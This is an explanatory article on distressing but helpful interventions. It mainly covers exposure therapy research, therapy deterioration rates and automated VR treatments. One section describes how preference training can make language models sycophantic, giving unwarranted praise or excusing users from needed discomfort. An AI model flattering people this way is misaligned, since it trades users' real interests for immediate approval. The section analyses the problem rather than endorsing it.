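# When Helping Requires Causing Distress: AI in Exposure Therapy, Grief Support, Hard Feedback and Confrontational Coaching

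## What does it mean for help to require distress?

Some kinds of help make people feel worse before they make them better off. Psychotherapists, editors, doctors and coaches sometimes frighten, sadden or embarrass the people they help, and often they know in advance that they will. People now also take their fears, drafts and drinking problems to chatbots, so the question of when a helper should be willing to upset someone applies to chatbots too. Distress here means unpleasant feelings, such as fear, shame, sadness or anger, during or soon after an interaction.

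### Four relations between distress and benefit

A man with a phobia of dogs sits in a therapist's office with a spaniel on a lead, which lies first by the far wall and then a little closer. An editor tells a novelist that her plot fails. A widow tells a counsellor everything that happened on the night her husband died, in order. A man seeing a counsellor about his drinking describes a quiet Friday at home, and the counsellor asks about the sixth beer he drank that night.

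Even if the help always worked, distress would relate to the benefit differently in each case. A crude way to see the difference is to ask whether the same meeting would still help if the person felt no distress.

Help for the man with the dog probably would not work without distress. He is doing exposure therapy, in which a person deliberately and repeatedly faces what they fear, in safety, until they learn that they can bear it and that the feared result does not come. Someone who feels no fear has little to learn about bearing it, so the distress is part of how the therapy works. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, make the same point about behavioural experiments, in which clients test an unhelpful belief, such as that people will reject them if they join a conversation. Experiments that provoke too little anxiety tend to fail because they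 change too little in what clients believe they can do. But the fear has no value of its own. Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald (2024), in *No pain, no gain revisited*, point out that a treatment with the same results and no added anxiety would be preferable.

The novelist would still benefit if the feedback didn't hurt, because learning that the plot fails is what helps her. The hurt is a by-product of that information, and a writer with a thicker skin could make the same revision with less distress. Her editor therefore has good reason to soften the delivery as long as the message stays clear. If the editor is wrong about the plot, the feedback hurts the novelist without helping her.

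The test hardly applies to the widow, because she already knows that her husband is dead. But it is difficult to imagine her going through that night in detail and feeling nothing, so the activity cannot be separated from the distress. Sadness comes with facing a loss, but it does not follow that the sadness itself helps, that more tears mean more progress, or even that going over the death helps at all.

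The drinker may also learn nothing new from the counsellor's question. If he cuts down because the sixth beer embarrasses him, the distress itself has pushed him to change. Distress also contributes to change in the phobia case, but the phobic man learns something by staying with his fear, whereas the drinker acts to get rid of his shame, which he could also do by not coming back. Pressure can also make behaviour worse. Scared Straight programmes expose young people at risk of offending to the dangers of prison life, hoping to deter them from crime. Verkooyen and colleagues cite a review of over 70 studies of potentially harmful therapies in which these programmes were among the clearest cases of possible harm. A question about beer is far milder, but anyone who uses distress to change people's behaviour needs evidence of how it actually changes.

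Real cases mix these relations. The widow may learn that she can bear the memory, which is close to what the phobic man learns about the dog. An editor can shame a writer as well as inform her.

### Distress and harm

Help causes harm when it leads to a lasting worsening in symptoms, functioning or circumstances, so none of this distress is harm merely because it hurts. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar definition, and requires the deterioration to last because some temporary discomfort is often part of psychological change. Baer and colleagues add that the person must end up worse than they would have been without the programme. They draw a parallel with physical exercise, which leaves many people sore and a small percentage injured.

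Specialists in digital mental health draw the line in about the same place. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-round survey of 20 experts. In the last round, 89% agreed that short-term distress from painful topics or anxiety-provoking situations is part of therapy and not a safety concern, while 83% agreed that someone must still monitor such worsening because it can lead to harm. They also agreed (89%) that any harm lasting more than six months should count as serious. They were divided on the cases in between, and half rejected the idea that triggering a panic attack should count as a serious adverse event. The survey measured opinions, not outcomes, but the experts are the people who would have to apply the distinction.

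Distress can outweigh the benefits of help even when it falls short of harm. Baer and colleagues imagine a psychologically healthy person who takes a mindfulness course for personal growth and has an intensely uncomfortable experience there. Even if the discomfort has no lasting effects, it may be far greater than the course's potential benefits could justify. Someone with a severe disorder, who already suffers a good deal every day, might reasonably accept the same experience.

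Help that feels pleasant can also do harm. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began around the 1940s, researchers gave one group of boys at risk of delinquency about five years of supportive counselling and left matched boys to the usual services. Thirty years after the study ended, as Duggan and colleagues recount, 59% of the matched pairs showed no benefit from the counselling. In the pairs that did differ, the counselled boys had done worse, with more deaths, mental disorder, alcoholism and reoffending. Those who had received the most help fared worst. Nobody has established why the counselling did harm, though one suggestion is that the boys picked up bad habits from each other at summer camp. The boys and their parents had been grateful for the counselling, so their gratitude was not a reliable sign that it had helped.

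### How often people leave therapy worse off

Verkooyen and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5 and 10% of adults in psychotherapy trials end treatment worse than they began it. This figure compares patients' condition before and after treatment, so it doesn't measure how many were harmed by therapy. That would require a comparison with how they would have fared untreated. Some patients were already declining when they arrived, and therapy failed to stop the decline or only slowed it. Others had something terrible happen to them during treatment.

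Duggan and colleagues think it is probably impossible to tell these explanations apart in an individual case. A randomised trial can separate them for a group, because chance decides who gets the therapy. In 2012, the monitors of a British trial of a problem-solving programme for adults with personality disorder noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among the people receiving the programme. The steering committee could not rule out that the programme was responsible and stopped recruitment.

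For depression, comparisons of deterioration with and without therapy mostly favour therapy. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) pools 18 trials and finds a 61% lower risk of deterioration with therapy than in the control groups. A larger meta-analysis of 228 trials, *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, puts deterioration at 5% with therapy and 12 to 13% without, although the researchers had to estimate the rates for some trials. A 5% deterioration rate can therefore be consistent with therapy protecting patients. The same seems to hold when no therapist is present. In *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, the odds of deterioration among people working through an online course alone were about 0.62 times those in control groups.

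One reason for caution is that only 6% of the trials that could have contributed to the 2018 analysis reported deterioration at all. Baer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which treated groups often deteriorated more than untreated ones. The pooled trials seem the better evidence, but they cover depression and little else. Therapy could also lower the average rate of deterioration while harming a few people, if it spares a larger number.

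The rates also depend heavily on what counts as getting worse. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* reanalyses trials of treatment for depressed young people. By the usual standard, which ignores any change small enough to be measurement error, 6% of treated patients deteriorated. When any real worsening is counted, the estimated rate is 19% for treated patients and 36% for the control groups. Even a real rise in scores can make patients seem to have declined more than they did. *Deterioration in mental health* (Låver, McAleavey and colleagues, 2026) discusses research in which patients with poor scores after therapy had become more aware of their problems than patients with good scores, so some of the apparent decline may have been better self-knowledge.

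A German trial applied the same reasoning to unwelcome information. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) analysed 948 people whose answers to an online questionnaire suggested undiagnosed depression. They were randomly assigned to receive an automatic message about this in standard wording, a message tailored to their answers, or no message. Neither message led to more deterioration in depression. However, a month later, 12.3% of the people who got the standard message scored worse on a question about suicidal thoughts, compared with 8.1% of those who got the tailored message and 6.4% of those who got none. By six months there was no clear difference. This was one result among many comparisons and may be due to chance, but it still deserves attention. It is more troubling because the team's earlier analysis had found no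 sign that the messages reduced depression or led people into treatment.

Verkooyen and colleagues studied whether feeling bad during therapy predicts how it turns out. They followed outpatients in Maastricht, most of whom had mild to moderate depression, anxiety or trauma-related disorders. After four sessions, and again at the end, patients marked which of 33 positive and 36 negative experiences they had had. The researchers counted an experience only if the patient attributed it at least partly to the therapy. A separate 45-item questionnaire measured symptoms and functioning before and after treatment. Of 130 people who enrolled, 80 provided usable data throughout.

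All 80 patients reported positive experiences at mid-treatment, and 69% reported at least one negative one. The most common negative experience was feeling overwhelmed by emotion (35%), followed by having more negative thoughts and memories (26%). By the end of treatment, half of the patients had clearly improved and one had clearly deteriorated. Patients with more positive experiences ended with fewer problems, even after the researchers adjusted for how unwell patients were at the start and whether they had a partner. Negative experiences did not predict outcomes after the same adjustments. Before adjustment, the article's text reports no correlation between negative experiences and final symptoms, but its table shows a small correlation (0.25), marked as statistically significant, between more negative experiences and worse outcomes.

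Verkooyen and colleagues take their results as further evidence against "no pain, no gain", the view that patients have to suffer in order to benefit. They seem right about therapy in general, but we can infer little from their results about the man with the dog. The study combines fear, painful memories and shame at being in treatment, across several kinds of therapy, and helpful and unhelpful distress could easily cancel out in such a total. The 50 people missing from the analysis may also have had the worst experiences.

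At the end of treatment, patients who had more negative experiences also rated their therapy as less beneficial (a correlation of −0.34). The ratings had almost no relation to how severe patients' symptoms were at that point (0.03), though final severity is not the same as improvement. Still, a therapist who set out to maximise these ratings would have much more reason to avoid upsetting patients than to cure them.

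### Language models and the pull towards pleasing

Developers use ratings of roughly this kind to train language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. A language model takes in text and calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, and it produces whole replies by repeating this step. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training in three stages. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to people instead of merely continuing their sentences. In preference training, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model to make replies like the chosen ones more likely. They may first build a second model that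 predicts the raters' choices and use its scores as a reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or they may adjust the model directly on the pairs (direct preference optimization, or DPO).

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement, praise or validation that tells users what they want to hear. Praising a good plot or comforting a widow is warranted, so it isn't sycophantic. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their definition on the difference between supporting a person and endorsing what the person believes or plans. Sycophancy can also occur without compliments. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates explicit praise from implicit affirmation, such as accepting the user's framing of a question. If the novelist asks only which publishers to approach, a chatbot can flatter her by supplying a list.

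*Complacent, Not Sycophantic (2026)* objects to the term "sycophancy," arguing that a sycophant flatters for personal advantage and that language models have no interests to advance. That is a fair complaint about the word's ordinary meaning, but the definition above describes a pattern in replies and doesn't require a motive.

Training on people's choices produces this pattern mostly because of timing. Suppose the novelist compares two replies, one admiring and one explaining that her plot fails. When she chooses, she has already felt all the hurt the critical reply will cause, but the better book is months away. She may still pick the criticism, since many writers want candour and a rater can foresee a later benefit, but she has to guess at that benefit. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on such judgements pushes models towards agreement and reassurance even when discomfort would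 better serve a person's longer-term interests, and that the later outcomes that might correct this are sparse, noisy and seldom measured.

The pressure is likely to be worst where distress is part of how the help works. A tactful reply to the novelist can be the preferred one and still contain the bad news. But for the man with the phobia, the reply that feels best may well be the one that removes the treatment by excusing him from meeting the dog.

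Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in current models comes from preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophantic agreement in one open model to the preference stage. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families at each training stage and found most of the sycophancy in place before preference training began. Their result shifts some responsibility from raters to developers, who choose the example answers for fine-tuning and can favour agreeable ones just as easily.

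## How does exposure therapy use distress, and how much does it need?

### A course of treatment

Before the man with the dog phobia meets a dog, his therapist explains why he is still afraid. Whenever he sees a dog, he crosses the road and feels relieved, so he never finds out what the dog would have done. The therapist proposes that he stop avoiding dogs, warns him that this will be frightening, and asks whether he is willing. His consent matters ethically, and also practically, because he has to do the exercises himself, many of them at home. The preparation can take weeks. In *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2022), 110 patients at a Berlin clinic had their first exposure at about the eighth session.

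The man and his therapist then write an exposure hierarchy, a list of feared situations ordered from easier to harder. A photograph of a dog might come near the bottom and a large dog off its lead near the top. They rate each situation on a distress scale, often from 0 (calm) to 100 (the worst he can imagine), though some clinics use 0 to 10. In *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues, 2025), each patient chose personal reference points at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so that a 75 meant something definite. In gradual exposure the patient starts low or in the middle of the list and works up. Starting at the top is called flooding. Many people, including many therapists, imagine exposure therapy this way, according to *Exposure to exposure* (Kemp, Benito and colleagues, 2023).

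Just before an exposure, the therapist asks the man what he is most worried will happen and how likely it is. He says that the spaniel will bite him. He then stays seated two metres from the dog, and every few minutes the therapist asks him to rate his distress. In Elsner and colleagues' study, therapists asked every three minutes for exactly 45 minutes. Afterwards the therapist asks whether the dog bit him, how he knows, and what he learned. These questions come from a session form in *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* by Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014). Exposure can also use imagined scenes, virtual reality or bodily sensations. For example, a person with panic disorder might run on the spot to make their heart pound.

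The man usually carries biscuits to distract dogs. If he brings them and the spaniel doesn't bite, he can credit the biscuits. Clinicians call this a safety behaviour. It is something a person does to reduce fear or prevent a feared outcome, but it also keeps them from learning that the outcome wouldn't have happened anyway. So the therapist asks him to leave the biscuits at home. A therapist's presence can reassure a patient in the same way. When Kooistra and colleagues treated people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the patients recounted their trauma aloud, and therapists would leave the room if being alone made the feared outcome seem more likely to the patient.

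For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), therapists use exposure and response prevention (ERP), in which the person also refrains from the rituals that relieve the fear. Someone afraid of contamination touches the sole of a shoe and then does not wash. Predictions are harder to test with OCD. As Elsner and colleagues point out, no session can show a patient that she won't get cancer in ten years. Many patients already know that the disaster they fear is unlikely, and testing a prediction by going home to check the stove would be too much like a ritual. But a patient can still find out whether her distress gets as bad as she expected.

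Even once the man is comfortable with the spaniel, his fear may come back with time, in a new place or after a fresh scare. Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, suggest that after several calm meetings he may conclude only that dogs are safe in this office, instead of revising his view of dogs in general. The narrower conclusion would reduce his fear faster but leave the old fear intact for the next dog that runs up to him in a park. This is a reason to repeat exposures with different dogs and in different places.

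### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They follow a simple learning rule that Berwian and colleagues describe, applied here to the man's estimate of the chance of a bite:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and differs between people. If a bite counts as 100, no bite counts as 0 and α is 0.3, the first exposure lowers the man's expectation of a bite from 80 to 80 + 0.3 × (0 − 80) = 56. The fear ratings don't follow a formula.

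| Exposure (illustration only) | Chance of a bite: before | Chance of a bite: after | Fear (0–100): start | Fear (0–100): end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sits two metres from the spaniel | 80% | 56% | 70 | 40 |
| Does the same three days later | 56% | 39% | 55 | 25 |
| Strokes the spaniel | 70% | 49% | 80 | 80 |
| Strokes it again | 49% | 34% | 65 | 40 |
| Strokes a stranger's dog in a park | 60% | 42% | 70 | 45 |

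The man is as frightened at the end of the session in which he first strokes the spaniel as he was at the start, but he is less sure that the dog will bite. Whether the session succeeded depends on why exposure works.

### Why facing the fear might help

On the older account, exposure works through habituation, meaning that a response weakens when its trigger is repeated. The psychologists Foa and Kozak built this into emotional processing theory in 1986. As Berwian and colleagues summarise it, effective exposure has three signs: the patient is afraid, which shows that the fear memory is active and open to new information; the fear falls during the session; and it falls further from one session to the next. On this view, the therapist should have kept the man stroking the spaniel until his rating fell from 80.

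In *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy* (2008), Craske, Kircanski and colleagues challenged the assumption that the level of fear during exposure shows how much a patient is learning. Their alternative, inhibitory learning, holds that the original association between dogs and danger survives treatment, but the patient forms a competing association between dogs and safety. This learning is driven by expectancy violation, the mismatch between what the patient expected and what happened. The man was 70% sure the dog would bite him and it didn't, so he could learn a good deal without calming down.

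The two accounts lead to different advice. *The Importance of Practicing at Home During and Following Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* follows the inhibitory approach and warns against asking a frightened child beforehand how many children dogs bite each year. A comforting answer would lower the child's expectation of being bitten, making it less surprising when the dog doesn't bite.

In inhibitory learning, distress can be part of what the patient is testing, not only a side effect of expecting something terrible to happen. Many patients expect that distress itself will make them lose control, faint or be unable to function. Kooistra and colleagues turned such fears into predictions that patients could test in a session, for instance by completing a simple task while upset. Patients have to become distressed to test these predictions.

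### Testing the accounts

Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, analysed 3,376 exposures by 268 patients in a German trial of treatment for panic disorder with agoraphobia. People with this condition fear panic attacks and avoid places where they might have one. The patients took buses, went to supermarkets and entered forests, predicting their peak fear from 0 to 10 before each exercise and reporting the actual peak afterwards. They expected 6.1 on average and felt 4.7. Both figures fell as patients repeated the exercises, but the gap between them hardly changed. Patients whose expected fear fell the most had the best results, on two of five measures right after treatment and on all five at follow-up. Changes in the gap did not predict the results on any measure.

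Hilleke and colleagues conclude that violating excessive expectations of fear is not necessary for improvement. That seems right, but the conclusion is narrow because the patients predicted how frightened they would be, not whether they would, for example, have a heart attack on the bus, which is the kind of expectation that matters most to inhibitory learning. The study also does not establish that a fall in expected fear makes people better. One of the outcome questionnaires measures anticipatory anxiety, which is nearly the same as expected fear, and the statistical model accounts for 99% of the variation in improvement on that questionnaire at follow-up. A figure that high suggests that the predictor and the outcome overlap.

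The Berlin study of OCD gives each account some support. Elsner and colleagues had patients do the same moderately difficult exercise twice within a few days. Patients whose distress fell more during the first exposure had a larger reduction in symptoms after 20 sessions, as the habituation account predicts. Those who finished the first exposure less distressed than they had expected were more likely to reach remission. Each extra point between expected and actual distress, on the 0 to 10 scale, roughly doubled the odds of remission.

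In the second exposure, however, the same kind of surprise was associated with lower odds of remission. Elsner and colleagues suggest that patients who were still overestimating their distress had failed to learn from the first exposure. That may be true, but only 17 patients reached remission and the model had 12 predictors, so neither result is reliable.

An experiment by Kooistra and colleagues provides stronger evidence about cause. They randomly assigned 60 people with PTSD to one of two kinds of 90-minute session. One group named what they feared would happen, rated its likelihood (68% on average) and tested it in several short exercises. The feared outcome did not occur in 81 of 88 exercises. The other group recounted the trauma repeatedly for about an hour, and their therapists never mentioned expectations. A week later, the groups did not differ in PTSD symptoms, heart rate or peak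 distress while listening to a recording about the trauma. Concern about feared outcomes fell further in the group that tested predictions, but that group started with more concern. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects, and a single session may be too short for the difference to show.

Kooistra and colleagues also describe an analysis by Pittig and others of 8,484 exposure records from patients with various anxiety disorders. Expectancy change predicted who got better, but expectancy violation did not. In the worked example, the drop in the man's expectation of a bite from 80% to 56% would matter more than the fact that he was wrong. A patient can be wrong every time and learn nothing if he decides that the spaniel was just unusually calm that day. Expectancy change may be the most promising current explanation, though it too rests on correlations. In *Mechanisms of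 Change in Exposure Therapy for Anxiety and Related Disorders*, a large international team still treats the question as open.

### Whether more distress brings more benefit

Neither account implies that the patients who suffer most will recover best. Therapists do look for some fear, though, because a calm patient may be facing the wrong thing. Elsner and colleagues excluded 15 people from their study because the exercise frightened them too little or too briefly. One of Kooistra and colleagues' patients stopped after 37 minutes, having rated their distress at 0 three times in a row.

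There is little evidence on whether distress beyond that minimum helps. *When Attempts to Help Backfire* (Dunning, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of treatment for anxious young people, cites a study in which those whose therapists encouraged harder exposure tasks had better outcomes, and a meta-analysis of 75 trials in which treatments containing more exposure had slightly larger effects. But harder tasks are not necessarily more distressing, and therapists may give them to patients who are already doing well. In the panic disorder trial, patients with higher expected fear overall improved more on only one of five measures at follow-up, and on none right after treatment. Hilleke and colleagues recommend a moderate level of fear based on other research, but did not compare different levels themselves.

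Safety behaviours make exposure less distressing, but Hilleke and colleagues cite several studies in which they also made it less effective. In their own data, safety behaviours were not clearly related to how much fear patients expected or felt, but the measure recorded only whether a patient had used any. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) argue that safety behaviours do not necessarily interfere with exposure, and set out the case that they can make it more acceptable and help people approach what they fear.

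It probably depends on what the behaviour does. Dunning and colleagues describe a child who is anxious about schoolwork and listens to music. If the child takes a short break with music and then returns to the difficult problem, the music is helping. If the child comes to believe that studying is bearable only with music, it has become a way of avoiding the fear. On this reasoning, the man with the phobia might reasonably hold his therapist's arm the first time he approaches the spaniel, provided that he later approaches it without holding on.

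Removing the distress altogether seems to make treatment much less effective. In one trial that Dunning and colleagues cite, 57% of young people responded to treatment centred on exposure, compared with 19% of those who learned relaxation. So exposure appears to need enough distress to show that patients are facing what they actually fear, but nobody has shown that adding more helps.

### Benefits and tolerability

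Most meta-analyses cover cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the family of treatments that includes exposure, rather than exposure alone. *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* pools results from Cochrane reviews and puts the effect of CBT on anxiety disorders at 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68), so the average treated patient ends up better off than about 75% of people in the comparison groups. The measured effect depends on the comparison group. In *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, online CBT for specific anxiety disorders and PTSD has effects of 0.55 to 1.15 against passive controls, but no significant advantage over active ones.

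Up to half of patients do not make clinically significant gains from exposure therapy, according to *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy*. In the Berlin study, the average OCD score fell from 24.2 to 18.5, a large change, but only 15.5% of patients had reached remission after 20 sessions.

A Swedish trial called SOMEX1 shows that exposure can be tolerable and still not worth recommending to everyone. The trial, reported in *Effect of internet-delivered exposure therapy versus healthy lifestyle promotion for patients* (Hybelius, af Winklerfelt Hammarberg and colleagues, 2025), recruited 161 people with persistent physical symptoms such as pain, fatigue or stomach trouble. Half received ten weeks of online exposure therapy with written support from a therapist, and the other half received advice and support on exercise, sleep and diet. In the exposure group,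 someone who avoided restaurants for fear of stomach pain might eat out without checking the menu first.

In the exposure group, 22% of people had at least one adverse event, usually a short-term increase in symptoms, compared with 19% in the lifestyle group. Symptoms worsened meaningfully in 11% of the exposure group and 9% of the lifestyle group. These differences are small, but the trial was too small to rule out a considerably higher risk with exposure. Fewer people completed exposure (66%) than lifestyle advice (80%), with completion defined as starting at least five of the ten modules. Among those who answered the final questionnaire, however, the exposure group was more satisfied with its treatment than the lifestyle group.

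Exposure was not superior on the main outcome, the overall burden of physical symptoms (d = 0.14). It did somewhat better at reducing patients' preoccupation with their symptoms (d = 0.31), and more of the exposure group had a noticeable improvement in symptom burden (64%, against 44%). Exposure's added effect on symptom burden was larger for patients with more severe symptoms at the start. It was almost zero (0.08) for someone who began with a score of 10 on the 30-point symptom scale, and 0.37 for someone who began at 15. Hybelius and colleagues conclude that therapists should reserve exposure for people with more severe problems. That seems sensible for this group of patients, since the milder cases can get much the same relief from something less demanding. The conclusion is less relevant to phobias or OCD, where fear is the main complaint.

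Patients can also find a session very hard and still rate it positively. A week after their session, patients in Kooistra and colleagues' study rated its burden at about 80 out of 100 and the experience at between 66 and 69 on a scale from negative to positive. Three patients declined to continue with the study, including one who stopped during the session.

Dunning and colleagues found little support for therapists' common worry that exposure will drive young people away or damage their trust. Two trials compared exposure-centred treatment with relaxation or with a more traditional mix of techniques, and neither found a difference in dropout. Children with OCD are less likely to drop out of exposure-based treatment than of other treatments. In another study, the relationship between therapist and child developed no differently when exposure began than it did in a supportive treatment without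 exposure.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on dropout. Dunning and colleagues found no research on direct harm from exposure in anxious children, and they cite a review in which only 28 of 132 psychotherapy studies had assessed harm systematically. They consider stopping too soon the most plausible danger. If a therapist ends an exercise because a child is upset, the child may conclude that the situation really was dangerous, or that she could not have coped with it.

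### Why therapists hold back

Fewer than a third of clinicians routinely use exposure with patients who are likely to benefit, according to Becker-Haimes, Klein and colleagues (2022) in *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions*. Lack of training is part of the reason. Kemp and colleagues cite surveys in which only 12 to 28% of providers had learned to deliver exposure, but even among providers with specialised training, fewer than half had ever used it with suitable patients.

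Practice varies a good deal. In *On the use of exposure therapy in the treatment of anxiety disorders*, a survey of Dutch cognitive behavioural therapists, 97.8% said they used exposure. Most frequently asked patients to face real situations on their own (78 to 83%, depending on the disorder), but far fewer frequently guided such exposures themselves (35 to 52%). The reasons may be practical, such as the time it takes to ride a bus with a patient, but having patients do exposures alone also spares therapists from watching their distress.

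Kemp and colleagues say that serious consequences from exposure are very rare, but many therapists believe that it is dangerous or that patients cannot tolerate it. They fear that symptoms will get worse, patients will drop out, or someone will sue. Therapists also have their own anxiety to deal with. Becker-Haimes and colleagues paraphrase a clinician who had just attended a 12-hour workshop and found the case for exposure convincing, but would never use it because "it would stress me out too much".

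Therapists who use exposure can still weaken it. Therapists who feel more anxious during a session are more likely to end the exercise early or coach the patient in deep breathing. Others offer reassurance, choose an easier task or apologise for the distress. In one survey that Kemp and colleagues cite, about 40% of therapists treating panic disorder taught controlled breathing during exposure, and most of them did so to make the exposure less unpleasant.

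Kemp and colleagues aptly compare these habits to patients' safety behaviours. If a therapist stops the man's exercise at the first sign of panic, they both feel better immediately. But she never sees whether he could have managed it, so she goes on believing that he couldn't. Relaxation exercises also calm patients at once, and therapists who learn them tend to adopt them quickly and keep using them. Preference training has a similar problem, in that relief comes immediately and the benefit of discomfort comes later.

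A therapist may have good reason to hesitate before an exposure. Becker-Haimes and colleagues give the example of a patient who has just learned of a death in the family, where reluctance to go ahead is probably sound judgement. Hesitation is avoidance when the therapist is responding to her own discomfort rather than the patient's interests.

After a day-long workshop, 162 community therapists had far fewer negative beliefs about exposure (d = 1.50). But Kemp and colleagues report that teaching alone generally does too little to change how therapists treat patients. Becker-Haimes and colleagues cite two studies in which training that also addressed therapists' anxiety led to better use of exposure than traditional training.

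In *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy*, Kemp, Rosen and colleagues (2026) tried treating the therapists' fear with exposure. After a four-hour workshop, 41 clinicians practised on a virtual patient who had to work up to tasks such as touching a shoe to their face. Every 45 seconds the clinician chose whether to make the task harder, make it easier or carry on, while the patient showed and voiced distress. Each clinician completed the scenario three times, either in a headset or on an ordinary computer.

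On a scale of negative beliefs from 0 to 84, clinicians' average scores fell from about 30 to 21 after the workshop and to between 16 and 17 after the practice. The gains held a month later, and the headset had no clear advantage over ordinary computers. Every clinician did the practice, so the trial cannot show how much of the later drop was due to it. In the group using ordinary computers, that drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

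In the simulation, the virtual patient's distress falls by about a point every two minutes as long as the exposure continues, which real patients' distress may not do. A clinician could gain confidence in exposure because she expects fear to fall on schedule, then lose that confidence with a patient whose fear stays high. Kemp, Rosen and colleagues did not measure how the clinicians later treated real patients.

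## Can software deliver exposure therapy?

Many therapists avoid exposure or cut it short because they find a patient's fear hard to watch. Software doesn't have this problem, and once it is built, treating one more patient costs little. But a program can't tell whether a patient with a dog phobia is looking at the dog or at the wall behind it, unless its designers give it a way to check.

### By telephone and on screen

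The first programs to guide exposure were scripted, meaning their designers had written in advance everything a patient would hear or read. One of them, BT Steps, took people with OCD through ERP using a workbook and an automated telephone line. In a 2002 trial, Greist and colleagues randomly assigned 218 patients to ten weeks of BT Steps, behaviour therapy from a clinician, or relaxation exercises. Symptom scores on a 40-point OCD scale fell by 5.6 points with BT Steps, 8.0 with a clinician and 1.7 with relaxation.

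FearFighter similarly guided people with phobias and panic disorder through exposure therapy on a computer screen. Marks and colleagues tested it in a 2004 trial of 93 patients, in which FearFighter users still had short meetings with a clinician. They improved about as much as patients guided entirely by a clinician and took up 73% less clinician time. But 43% of them dropped out, compared with 24% of the clinician-guided patients, although a gap of that size could be due to chance in such a small trial.

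Both programs gave instructions, and the patients then did their exposures at home or in the street. The software received only the information they chose to report.

### Automated virtual reality

In virtual reality (VR), the program also controls the feared situation. Freeman, Haselton and colleagues (2018), in *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality*, tested a program for fear of heights. A virtual coach, voiced by an actor, asks users what they fear will happen, such as falling or the building collapsing, and how certain they are of it, from 0 to 10. Users then pick one of the lower floors of a virtual ten-storey office block and do tasks near the drop. In an easy task, a safety barrier gradually lowers, and in a harder one, users walk out on a platform over the atrium. The coach encourages them to give up safety behaviours, such as closing their eyes, holding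 on to something or repeating a comforting phrase.

Freeman and colleagues say they did not design the program as exposure therapy, because the coach never asks users to stay in a situation until their anxiety falls. That definition is narrow, and therapists who follow the inhibitory learning approach would still recognise the program as exposure.

The participants spent about two hours in the headset over two weeks. Their average score on a fear questionnaire scored from 16 to 80 fell from 52.5 to 28.1, while scores in an untreated comparison group hardly changed. Nobody reported an adverse event, though two people stopped because they found the sessions too difficult. All 49 people in the treatment group had lower scores at the end, including two who never attended a session, so the program can't have caused every improvement.

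An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect of therapist-led exposure for phobias at 1.1 standard deviations. The effect in this trial was 2.0, and Freeman and colleagues conclude that their program is at least as good as the best face-to-face treatment and most likely better. This doesn't follow, partly because the trial's comparison group got no treatment. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to the program's coach or a therapist to find out whether the coach is better. The trial also relied on questionnaires, so nobody checked whether participants could stand on a real balcony. Oxford VR, the company that owns the program, helped design the trial.

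The same group at Oxford then tried automated VR with much more unwell people. Freeman, Lambe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated virtual reality therapy to treat agoraphobic avoidance and distress*, recruited 346 patients with psychosis whose anxiety made it hard to go outside. Half received a program called gameChange as well as their usual care. It offers six scenes, including a bus, a café and the patient's own front door opening onto the street, each with five levels of difficulty. In the café, a child blows bubbles and the patient has to burst them, which means moving closer to the other customers while they all stare.

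After six weeks, the gameChange group could do about half a task more than the usual-care group, out of eight tasks such as travelling several stops on a bus alone. By 26 weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, patients who began with severe avoidance could do about two more of the eight tasks at 26 weeks than similar patients without the program. That would make a real difference to someone who can't leave the house alone. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results, and it involves only 78 people.

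The most recent of the three trials, reported in *Automated virtual reality therapy to treat needle fears (trypanophobia) in adolescents* (Freeman, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), included 60 people aged 12 to 15. The program is a good example of an exposure hierarchy in software. Users first look for needles in the display cases of a virtual school museum, then pick needles up, then inject jam into doughnuts and medicine into penguins. Next they queue in a sports hall and watch another student have a vaccination. Finally, a virtual nurse gives them an injection and takes their blood, and they can watch the needle go in. The program also teaches them to tense their muscles, which raises blood pressure and helps prevent fainting.

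In a randomised trial, needle fear fell by at least a third in 19 of the 30 adolescents who used the program and in none of the 30 who did not. The trial did not test whether the adolescents could then have a real injection. In a pilot study with a dozen adolescents, they got further through a series of increasingly difficult tasks with real medical equipment after treatment than before, but there was no comparison group.

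| | Fear of heights | Going outside, with psychosis | Fear of needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 100 | 346 | 60 |
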